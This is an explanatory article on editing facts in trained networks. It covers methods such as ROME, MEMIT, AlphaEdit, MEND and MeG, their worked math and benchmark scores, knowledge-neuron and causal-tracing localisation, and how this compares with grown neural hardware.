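# Changing a trained neural system by editing its connections: from language models to grown neural hardware

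## What would it mean to edit a trained system's structure instead of updating its software?

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units and the connections between them. Training sets the strength of each connection, and almost everything the network has learned is stored in those strengths. In an artificial network, each strength is a number called a weight. Synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another, play roughly the same role in a brain.

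A trained network still makes mistakes, and some of what it has learned goes out of date. The usual remedy is more training. Another approach is to alter the network so that one fact changes and the rest stays as it was. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach back to 2020. The most literal form of this approach is a direct edit, which means choosing particular connections and computing new strengths for them. Nearly all the evidence on direct edits comes from language models, the networks that produce text in systems such as ChatGPT. It is much less clear whether anything similar could work in hardware whose connections form by growth.

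### Units, weights and layers

A unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each one by the weight of the connection it came through, and adds up the results. It passes on the sum, usually after a simple adjustment such as setting negative values to zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input to the next. The weights between two layers form a table of numbers, or matrix.

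A toy network shows how changing one weight can change an answer. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the question of which university Watts Humphrey attended, where the edit changes the answer from "Trinity College" to "University of Michigan". Suppose two units, A and B, feed a score for each university, and the network answers with the higher-scoring one. The question about Humphrey sets A to 1 and B to 0.5, while a question about another Trinity graduate sets A to 1 and B to 0.

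| Score for | Weight from A | Weight from B | Humphrey | Other graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity College | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Michigan, before any edit | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Michigan, weight from A raised | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Michigan, weight from B raised | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Before the edit, the network answers Trinity for both people. Raising the weight from either A or B changes its answer for Humphrey to Michigan. But both questions activate unit A, so raising the weight from A also changes the answer for the other graduate to Michigan, while raising the weight from B leaves that answer unchanged. Much of the difficulty of editing real networks is in finding a change that affects only the intended answer, when there are billions of weights instead of four and the units have no labels.

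Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token position through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, as a weighted sum. The MLP layer then works on one position at a time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write its calculation as

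MLP(h) = GELU(h W₁) W₂

where h is the list of numbers at that position, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and GELU is a smooth function that lets large positive values through and suppresses negative ones. On their account attention gathers what is already in the text, while the MLP layer adds information stored in W₁ and W₂. Studies they review found that MLP layers behave like a memory: an input pattern (the key) reaches a matrix, and the matrix returns an output pattern (the value). That finding is the reason most fact edits aim at MLP layers.

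In training, the network predicts the next token over a vast amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight accordingly. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a trained network with a smaller set of new examples. No one decides which weight will hold which fact in either process.

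### Three meanings of "grown"

For this reason, people in the field often describe language models as grown. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats a saying of Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares training to raising a plant, where people choose the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. "Grown" is a metaphor here, since training produces a set of numbers on ordinary chips.

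Some non-living hardware physically grows. *Dendritic organic electrochemical transistors grown by electropolymerization for 3D neuromorphic engineering* (2021) describes an experiment with two gold wires in a water-based solution of EDOT, the building block of a conductive plastic. An electrical signal made branching fibres grow from both wires until they touched and formed connections. Higher signal frequencies produced straighter, wire-like fibres, while lower ones produced more and thicker branches. *Theoretical modeling of dendrite growth from conductive wire electropolymerization* (2021) points out that growth could supply only the connections that turn out to be useful, whereas conventional designs lay down every possible connection before training and then adjust the strengths.

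Living neurons in a laboratory dish also grow, extending fibres and forming synapses without anyone placing them. The synapses keep changing strength with activity, which biologists call plasticity. The term "grown neural hardware" covers both cultured neurons and polymer fibres, but not language models, even if their contents are in some sense grown.

### Where the structure is a file, and where it is a material

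A language model's weights are stored in a file. *Visualizing Weights*, an article on how to read networks from the inside, likens weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program. Changing a weight therefore changes both the network's structure and its software. The result is a new file, which its owner can copy to any number of machines or replace with the old one if the edit goes wrong. So for language models there is little difference between editing structure and updating software. An editor can still choose whether to compute new values for particular weights or let further training set them.

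This convenience depends on a feature of digital hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) explains that every processor implements a fixed set of basic operations and programs refer only to those operations, so physical differences between two chips make no difference to the program. Kleiner draws on a 2022 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, who called the knowledge in such a program immortal because it survives the loss of any one machine. Hinton contrasted this with a system that learns by exploiting the unknown quirks of its own hardware. The values it learns "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", and he called such computation mortal. *Mortal Computation* (2023) makes the broader point that the software in such a system cannot be separated from the hardware, so its knowledge and behaviour are lost when the hardware fails.

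Grown hardware appears to lie close to the mortal end. According to *Brain-inspired polymer dendrite networks for morphology-dependent computing hardware* (2024), a polymer network's properties depend on its layout and the shape of its fibres as well as on the plastic itself, and past inputs seem to affect its output. Changing such a device's behaviour beyond what different inputs can produce requires changing the material. There may be no file to replace and no earlier version to restore. A change designed for one device may also be wrong for another, because the two may have grown differently.

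The divide is not absolute. *SOMA* (2026), which presents an artificial neuron circuit made from the same family of polymers, reports that voltage pulses can change the conductivity of fibres after they have grown, so the strength of a connection need not be final. Much also depends on what "mortal" means, and Kleiner notes two possible readings of Hinton. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer does not fully know. Good enough measurements would then reveal those details, and the difficulty of editing would lie in building the instruments. On the second, the hardware does something that the standard theory of computation leaves out, so even an accurate list of connection strengths might not be enough to predict the effect of an edit.

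### Direct editing and its alternatives

The most thorough way to change a language model is to train a new one from the beginning, but that takes far too much computing power to do for a single fact. Fine-tuning takes less, but Wang and colleagues write that it can still need a lot and, without constraints, may overwrite knowledge that nobody wanted to change. A direct edit is meant to leave other knowledge alone, but it is not always quicker. Yao and colleagues timed ten edits on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Fine-tuning a single layer took between 36 and 59 seconds, depending on the set of facts, while ROME, a method that computes a change to one weight matrix, took between two and a half and three minutes. ROME also needs statistics about the network that can take hours or days to gather beforehand, though they can be reused for many edits.

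Other methods leave the weights alone. One supplies the new fact as text, either by putting it in front of every prompt or by having a search system fetch it from a collection of documents. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) argues for doing this instead of editing. It works even when the user has no access to the weights, but someone has to maintain the text and get the right piece of it into the prompt each time. Hybrid methods attach a separate memory or a few extra units to an otherwise frozen network. Salehoof and colleagues judge that these give up deep integration of the new fact in return for stability and easy reversal.

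Another option is to add a signal to the network's activity while it runs. Amodei describes how Anthropic found a pattern of activity that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. The resulting model, Golden Gate Claude, brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This kind of intervention can leave every weight unchanged, and its effect lasts only as long as the signal does. Supplied inputs and added signals matter especially for grown hardware, because neither requires reading or setting a connection.

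### What counts as a good edit

The Humphrey example also serves to define the four criteria by which researchers judge an edit.

- **Reliability**: asked "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?", the edited network answers "University of Michigan".
- **Generalisation**: it gives the same answer to rewordings, such as "Where did Watts Humphrey go to university?"
- **Locality**: its answers to unrelated questions, for instance about where somebody else studied, stay as they were.
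- **Portability**: it draws the right consequences. Asked which city Humphrey lived in as a student, it answers Ann Arbor and no longer Dublin.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes reliability, generalisation and locality as the traditional tests, with later benchmarks checking consequences. Yao and colleagues, who introduced portability as a measure, state the basic aim formally. If f is the original network, f* the edited one and y* the new answer, then

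f*(x) = y* for every prompt x within the scope of the edit, and f*(x) = f(x) for every prompt outside it.

By this definition, a perfectly local edit leaves the network's answers to unrelated prompts unchanged, even if they are wrong. Researchers can't check every unrelated prompt, so they test a sample, and their choice of sample can determine the result. T-Patcher, a method that adds one unit for each correction, scored 96% for locality on GPT-J when Yao and colleagues drew the unrelated questions from a separate collection, but 8% when they used facts of the same kind as the edited one.

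Their results for GPT-J on ZsRE, a standard set of questions, show why a single score is not enough. The figures are percentages, and the portability column covers only consequences one step away from the edit, like the one tested by the question about the city.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 55 | 49 | 37 | 1 |
| Direct edit (ROME) | 99 | 95 | 99 | 51 |
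| Supplied text (IKE) | 100 | 100 | 59 | 55 |

Direct editing looks very good in these tests, while supplied text also sways answers to unrelated questions. But the tests made one edit at a time and undid it before the next, and no one would maintain a model that way in practice.

Results were less favourable in a more realistic comparison. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) fed 283 recent findings about cancer treatments to five models of four to eight billion weights, in 48 weekly batches, and compared 12 methods. Further training raised accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points on the original questions, 36 on rewordings and 19 when the question named the two treatments in reverse order. Of the two methods that edit weights directly, MEMIT gained 21 points on the original questions and AlphaEdit lost 9, and both substantially damaged the models' knowledge of neighbouring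 facts. Search-based methods gained 11 points at best, partly because the search often missed the right document. When the prompt included the correct evidence, gains were about 20 to 50 points on every type of task. No method meaningfully improved performance on open-ended questions that required the model to reason with the new finding or recommend a treatment.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), however, reports the reverse order for rewordings, with targeted edits carrying over much better than fine-tuning. That test used a different type of language model and constrained the fine-tuning so that both approaches disturbed unrelated knowledge about equally. Thede and colleagues did not match the approaches this way, and their further training disturbed some unrelated knowledge, though less than the weight edits did. Direct editing probably compares best when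 there are few edits and side effects matter a lot, and worst when updates keep arriving.

### Why language models come first

Language models are the natural place to study direct editing because researchers can access them more fully than any brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by someone who studies artificial networks, describes the differences. A researcher can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, read every connection and its weight, switch units off, and change individual weights. Other researchers can then repeat the work on exactly the same network.

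Neuroscientists can record from only some of the cells in a brain. Even a complete wiring map would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Neuroscientists can silence or activate neurons with light, but they soon lose access to the cells they have studied, because probes have to come out, animals die, and neurons change over time.

Researchers can read and set every weight in a language model, so these models are a test of whether full access is enough to edit a trained system. If researchers still fail to change one fact cleanly, then better probes will not by themselves make grown hardware editable. Success would be weaker evidence that grown hardware can be edited, because a weight keeps the value an editor gives it, while a synapse may drift with the next burst of activity and a polymer fibre may be impossible to set to an exact value.

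Even in the favourable case, only those who hold the weight file have full access. Yao and colleagues point out that outsiders could reach ChatGPT and GPT-4 only through an interface that hides the weights. Those who can read the weights may still not understand them. Amodei, whose company trains such models and has all their weights, writes that how these matrices carry out their tasks "isn't obvious".

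## How can a single fact be rewritten in a network's weights?

A common way to rewrite a fact is to treat a single weight matrix as a memory and compute a change that makes it return a new output for one subject while disturbing its other contents as little as possible. Other methods train a second network to produce the new weights.

### A matrix as a memory

Fact edits usually change W₂, the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, so W means W₂ from here on. Its key k is the output of the first matrix after GELU, and the layer adds the value v to the numbers already at that token position. In symbols, with the key as a column to the right of W:

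v = W k

A small example shows how one matrix can hold several memories. Suppose keys and values have two entries each. Multiplying W by the key (1, 0) returns the first column of W, and multiplying it by (0, 1) returns the second. The two columns are therefore two stored values, and an editor can change one without changing the other. A third key, such as (0.6, 0.8), returns 0.6 times the first column plus 0.8 times the second, so a change to either column affects its value.

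Real keys have thousands of entries, but a network uses far more keys than that, and many of them have to overlap. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, assume that training leaves W as the best compromise. By this they mean the matrix with the smallest total squared error over all the pairs it stores:

‖W k₁ − v₁‖² + ‖W k₂ − v₂‖² + …

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The idea goes back to work on associative memory by Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson in 1972. For a language model it remains an assumption, because training adjusts W to predict text and involves no list of keys and values. It also differs from the view that each unit holds a memory by itself, since here a fact may be spread across the whole matrix.

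This account does not depend on attention. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same kind of edit to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, on the grounds that any linear transformation can act as such a memory.

### Finding the layer, the key and the value

Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It splits a fact into a subject (Watts Humphrey), a relation (attended) and an object (University of Michigan), then replaces the object.

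The editor first chooses a layer. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They were guided by causal tracing, a test that corrupts the network's activity and then restores parts of it. Later users often skip this test. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, ran ROME at a software library's default layer.

The editor next finds the subject's key, k*, by running the network on text that ends with the name and recording the numbers that reach W at the name's last token. Each position in these models draws only on earlier tokens, so in the prompt "Watts Humphrey attended", the word "attended" cannot affect the key. The key therefore represents the person rather than any one fact about him. It varies a little with the text before the name, so ROME averages it over short random openings (50 in the paper's main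 text, 20 in its appendix). Without the openings, the method's overall score fell from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100.

The edit works in only one direction because the key belongs to the subject. An editor who changes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" has to make a second edit for "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which has a different subject and therefore a different key.

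The editor then looks for the new value, v*. No weights change at this stage. The editor substitutes a trial list of numbers, z, for the MLP layer's output at the last token of the name, and lets the rest of the network run. Gradient descent, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, adjusts z instead, for at most 20 steps. It tries to make this quantity small:

−log P_z(new object | prompt) + D

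Here P_z is the probability that the network gives the new object when z is in place, so the first term shrinks as "University of Michigan" becomes more likely. D measures how far the substitution shifts the network's predictions for "Watts Humphrey is a". The second term matters because z has to hold everything this layer contributes about Humphrey, and a poorly chosen z could change the network's predictions about what he is.

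The safeguard does not always work. After an edit that credited the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL generated text claiming that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. In text generated by the larger GPT-J, *Sonic Drift 2* was still a game.

### Writing the new pair into the matrix

With k* and v* in hand, ROME computes the edited matrix W′ in one step:

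W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

- Wk* is the value that the matrix returns for the subject now, and v* − Wk* is the gap between that and the value the editor wants.
- C is the key covariance, C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys the network already uses. Its entries record how strongly each pair of key entries tends to be active together.
- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Multiplying k* by it turns the change away from directions that existing keys use heavily.
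- The sign ᵀ lays a column on its side, as a row.
- (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, which scales the change so that k* returns exactly v*.
- L is therefore a column, proportional to the gap.

Multiplying a column by a row gives a table of numbers, or matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one, which gives the method its name. The edit may change every weight in W, but only in this pattern.

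The formula follows from two requirements. W′ must map k* to v*, and it must have the smallest squared error on the old pairs of all the matrices that do so. If V holds the old values, the original matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Requiring W′k* = v* adds a term, giving W′C = VKᵀ + L(k*)ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = L(k*)ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. The condition W′k* = v* then determines L.

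Nobody has a list of all the keys a network uses, but the formula requires only C. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys recorded while the network processed Wikipedia articles. They recorded keys for every token, not just names.

The same algebra predicts the side effects. For any other key k, the edited matrix returns

W′k = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The number s is the share of the edit that applies to k. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has no overlap with it after accounting for C.

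### A worked example

Let C and W both be the identity, the matrix that returns every key unchanged. W then maps the subject's key, k* = (1, 0), to itself, but the editor wants it to map to v* = (0, 2). The gap is (−1, 2). Since C⁻¹k* is (1, 0) and (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is 1, L equals the gap. The change has rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), and adding it to W gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

The edited key now returns (0, 2), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because its overlap with k* is zero. But the key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so 60% of the gap is added to its output, which changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 2). It matches the edited subject's value exactly only because of the numbers in this example. Through the same kind of overlap, a language model edited to change a fact about Humphrey could give Michigan as the university of someone else with a similar key.

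C can reduce the leak to an overlapping key if that key is common. An identity C corresponds to a sample that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. If the sample also contains (0.6, 0.8) nine times, the leak to that key falls from 60% to about 9%, and the key returns roughly (0.51, 0.98). But the edit now also changes the output for (0, 1), to about (0.64, −0.28). ROME thus protects common keys by letting rare ones change more, and it protects none completely.

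### Thousands of facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands together. It places all the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and all the gaps between wanted and current values in a matrix R. The change to W is then

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the average covariance of existing keys times a number, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old memories count against the new ones.

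*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT both aim to preserve old pairs and memorise new ones, but differ in how strictly they enforce the second aim. ROME requires the edited key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT allows some error and balances its square against the squared errors on old pairs. In the example, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT's formula would move the edited key's value only halfway, to (0.5, 1), and would also halve the leak to (0.6, 0.8).

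MEMIT also spreads each fact over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be more robust. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. The editor first finds the activity at layer 8 that would make the network give the new answer. It then changes layer 3 to supply one-sixth of the difference between the current activity and this target, layer 4 to supply one-fifth of what remains, and so on, with layer 8 supplying the rest. After each change the editor computes the keys again, since changing one layer alters what reaches the next.

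Rewriting facts this way is slow. Meng and colleagues needed about seven and a half hours to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, though they note that most of the steps could run in parallel.

### Keeping chosen keys fixed

MEMIT makes a tradeoff between preserving old knowledge and adding new knowledge. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this tradeoff in *AlphaEdit* by allowing only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of keys, K₀. If ΔK₀ = 0, the change Δ leaves the values for those keys the same, however large Δ is. Such changes lie in the null space of K₀.

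To find that space, AlphaEdit takes keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computes K₀K₀ᵀ. It splits this matrix into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how far the keys extend along it. AlphaEdit keeps only the directions along which the keys don't extend and uses them to build a projection matrix P. Multiplying a weight change by P removes the part that would affect the protected keys. AlphaEdit computes P once and can reuse it for every later edit.

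If the protected key in the example is (0.6, 0.8), each row of the change must be a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), the only direction perpendicular to that key. To move the edited key's value by (−1, 2), the rows must be (−1, 0.75) and (2, −1.5). The new matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (2, −0.5). The protected key returns (0.6, 0.8) again, but the edit now damages the output for (0, 1), which ROME had left unchanged.

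| Key | Before | ROME | MEMIT's formula | AlphaEdit, no regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) | (0.3, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, −0.5) |

ROME's formula would approach the last column if (0.6, 0.8) became increasingly common in the sample used to compute C. The formula strongly favors leaving the outputs for common keys unchanged, and AlphaEdit makes this a requirement.

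The full method adds a penalty on the size of the change (the regularisation) and another on disturbing the keys of earlier edits, K_p. Its solution closely resembles MEMIT's:

MEMIT, with earlier edits: Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K_pK_pᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit: Δ = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity. MEMIT counts the old keys as a cost inside the bracket, while AlphaEdit drops that cost and relies on P. The size penalty has a price of its own. In the example it would stop the edit 39% of the way, at about (0.61, 0.78), though its effect is weaker when keys are longer.

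With only two dimensions, any change does some harm. A real matrix has thousands, and AlphaEdit confines the change to directions in which the 100,000 sampled keys have almost no component. This will do little harm if the network's other keys also avoid those directions, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover them. Even for the sampled keys, the guarantee is only approximate, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and Fang and colleagues treat directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01 as unused. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main editing scores but found that the protection weakens when editing continues well beyond the original tests.

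A later method, described in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), protects the main directions of the weight matrix itself by weakening or removing the part of a change that lies along them. It needs no sample of facts, but it assumes that the strongest patterns in the weights are the ones worth keeping.

### Editors that learn to predict the change

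All of these methods rely on an explicit theory of what W does. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) instead introduced MEND, a set of small networks that learn from examples how to edit a large one.

MEND starts from the change that fine-tuning would make. For one token position, the fine-tuning gradient for a weight matrix is a column times a row, δuᵀ, where u is the matrix's input (the key, for W) and δ is how much the error changes with each entry of the matrix's output. A single fine-tuning step for that position therefore has the same form as a ROME edit with C set to the identity, and it changes the outputs for overlapping keys in the same way.

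This form also makes the learning problem manageable. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a gradient with 100 million entries, but u and δ together have only 20,000. MEND's networks take u and δ and return adjusted versions, ũ and δ̃. The edited matrix is

W̃ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

where α is a step size that MEND also learns. Before training, the networks return u and δ unchanged, so MEND starts out as ordinary fine-tuning.

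Each training example contains a fact to edit, a rewording of the question and an unrelated question. After MEND makes the edit, the training procedure penalises MEND if the edited model gives a low probability to the right answer for the rewording, or if the model's predictions for the unrelated question have shifted. This trains MEND directly for generalisation and locality, whereas ROME relies only on its assumptions about keys to achieve both.

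Mitchell and colleagues report that training the editor takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion weights. By the ROME paper's estimate, each edit then takes about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME on GPT-2 XL. The method is still in use, and *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that read medical images as well as text. But a learned editor depends on its training examples, and early comparisons showed this dependence.

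### What the early scores measured

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested ROME against MEND and other methods on CounterFact, their own collection of 21,919 false statements. They chose false statements so that a method could not score well just because the model already gave the answer a high probability. One record says that Gazi University is in Glasgow, when it is actually in Ankara. The record includes two rewordings of the statement and ten prompts about other organisations that are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent.

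The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, with one edit at a time. The first two columns show how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The third shows how often it still preferred the true answer for a neighbour. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
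| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Changing a few selected units (Knowledge Neurons) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. Training MEND on the same kind of edit improved its results on rewordings but made it apply the new answer to nearly all the neighbours. The poor result for individual units supports treating the matrix as a whole, at least in this implementation.

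These scores are generous, because a model passes if it rates one answer as more probable than the other, even if it would produce neither. The average margins are more informative. After a ROME edit, the new answer led by 98 percentage points on the edited prompt and 63 on rewordings. With standard MEND, the lead on rewordings was only 12. The neighbour column has a similar weakness. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's predictions for a neighbour can change a lot and still pass, as long as the edited answer does not become more probable than the true one.

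The other early test used ZsRE and measured how often the new answer was the model's top choice. ROME scored 99.8% on the edited question. MEND scored 75.9% as supplied and 99.4% after training on ZsRE, and the trained version also beat ROME on reworded questions. GPT-2 XL's accuracy on unrelated questions was 24.2% both before and after ROME's edits. Yao and colleagues reported 99% locality for ROME on the same collection, but they counted answers that stayed the same, while Meng and colleagues counted correct answers. When Liu and Xu's team put 2,000 such questions to a version of Llama 3, a newer model, its answers agreed with the official ones only about a third of the time.

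MEMIT's first results also used the CounterFact measure, but with 10,000 simultaneous edits. GPT-J assigned the new answer a higher probability than the true one on 98.9% of edited prompts and 88.6% of rewordings, and the true answer a higher probability for 73.7% of neighbours. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% on edited prompts in the same test, but the fine-tuned model's text broke down into repetition, which comparing two probabilities cannot detect.

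### Generating weights for each question

MEMIT has to fit all its new facts into the same few matrices. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) presents MeG, a method that leaves those matrices unchanged. It adds one unit to one MLP layer and gives that unit different weights for each question.

To prepare it, they freeze the language model and, for each new fact, adjust only the weights of the added unit until the model gives the new answer. This yields one set of weights per fact. They then train a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images from captions, to generate these weights from the text of the question. A separate text encoder turns the question into input for the diffusion model, and is trained to give similar codes to different wordings of the same question.

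Another network determines whether a question concerns an edited fact. Wan and colleagues give every edited question an arbitrary label from 0 to 9 and train this network to reproduce the labels. It confidently picks one label when a question resembles those in training, and otherwise spreads its guesses across several. If the spread is too wide, the added unit gets weights of zero and the model answers exactly as it did before the edit.

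Researchers tested 10,000 ZsRE edits in two ways. In the usual test, the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct tokens before it. In the stricter test, it writes the whole answer by itself. On GPT-J, MEMIT left 72% of answers to unrelated questions unchanged in the usual test but only 20% in the stricter one, so older scores may miss a lot of damage. MeG kept 84% of these answers unchanged in the stricter test and gave the new answer to 99% of edited questions. Both methods gave the new answer to about 62% of reworded questions.

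Much of MeG's locality comes from the network that recognises edited questions. When Wan and colleagues removed this network in tests on Phi-2, a smaller model, locality in the stricter test fell from 91% to 49%, still well above MEMIT's 7%. Generating the weights adds about 0.03 seconds per question, around 6% of the total running time.

MeG is closer to the hybrid methods than to ROME, and an owner can undo all the edits by detaching the added parts. However, the 10,000 facts are now stored in the diffusion model's weights, so correcting one later means changing another trained network. A simpler generator cut training time by 90%, but on Llama 3 its accuracy on rewordings in the stricter test was 45%, compared with 61% for the diffusion model.

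## How do researchers find where knowledge is stored, and does that show where to edit?

ROME and MEMIT compute a weight change only after someone has chosen a layer. Meng and colleagues based their choice on causal tracing, assuming that an editor should find the part of the network that holds a fact and change it there. Other researchers have since tested this assumption one fact at a time. Their methods find parts of a network that affect an answer, but editing those parts has mostly worked no better than editing others.

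### Knowledge neurons

One early method was to search for individual units, which Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) called knowledge neurons in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. These are units of an artificial network, not living cells. The researchers used BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, so they could test a fact with a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __". BERT has 12 layers, each with 3,072 units in the middle of its MLP, which gives about 37,000 candidates for every fact.

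Each unit gets a score for how much the correct answer depends on it. If a is the unit's normal activity on the prompt, and P(x) is the probability of the correct answer when the unit is held at activity x, then

score = (a/20) × [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)]

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the unit's activity. The sum follows the probability in 20 steps as the unit goes from silent to normal. It therefore comes close to P(a) − P(0), the amount of probability that would disappear if the unit were switched off.

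A unit can score highly because it responds to a word or a grammatical pattern in the prompt. To filter out such units, Dai and colleagues scored units on an average of about nine rewordings of each fact and kept only those that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 units per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the share of rewordings on which a unit had to score highly until the average fell between two and five.

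Setting the units to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to units chosen only for being highly active changed the probability by less than 2%. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 units on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

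Dai and colleagues also tried to use the units for editing. Each unit adds its own list of numbers, stored as weights in W₂, to the MLP layer's output. They edited each list by subtracting the numbers that represent the old answer and adding eight times those that represent the new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random units. But the units do not control the answer by themselves, since the correct answer kept about 70% of its probability on average even when all of them were silenced.

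Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. BERT had to choose between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to match a noun. The search found one unit for singular words and another for plural words, and it found the plural unit for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Grammar was as localised as facts by the same measures, and its units lay in the same top layers.

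Silencing the plural unit lowered the probability of plural words that the search had not used, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun (as in "scattered rioting") but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues infer that the unit reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Editing the units changed the model's final choice in at most 5.2% of cases.

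Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. This dispute is partly about what counts as knowledge. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain, and Niu and colleagues hold that a system with real knowledge would treat the two as equivalent. Someone with a looser definition could accept these results and still say that the MLP layers store facts. But whatever the definition, if the search finds a few units for plurals as well as for facts, then finding a few units is weak evidence of a special store of facts.

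### Causal tracing

In causal tracing, researchers damage the network's activity and then look for the part whose repair brings the answer back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. Run the network on the prompt and record its internal state at every token position and layer. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
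2. Run the prompt again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt once more. At one token position and one layer, replace the state with the one recorded in step 1, then let the remaining layers run normally.
4. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every position and layer.

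The recovery is called the tracing effect:

tracing effect = P(answer | noised subject, restored state) − P(answer | noised subject)

Dividing the effect by the total loss, 0.922 here, gives the fraction of the loss that was recovered. For example, if restoring one state brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the loss.

Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, so the method cannot precisely pick out a single layer. The Space Needle example restores ten layers, and most of Hase and colleagues' experiments restore five, so the effect they report for layer 6 comes from restoring layers 4 to 8 together.

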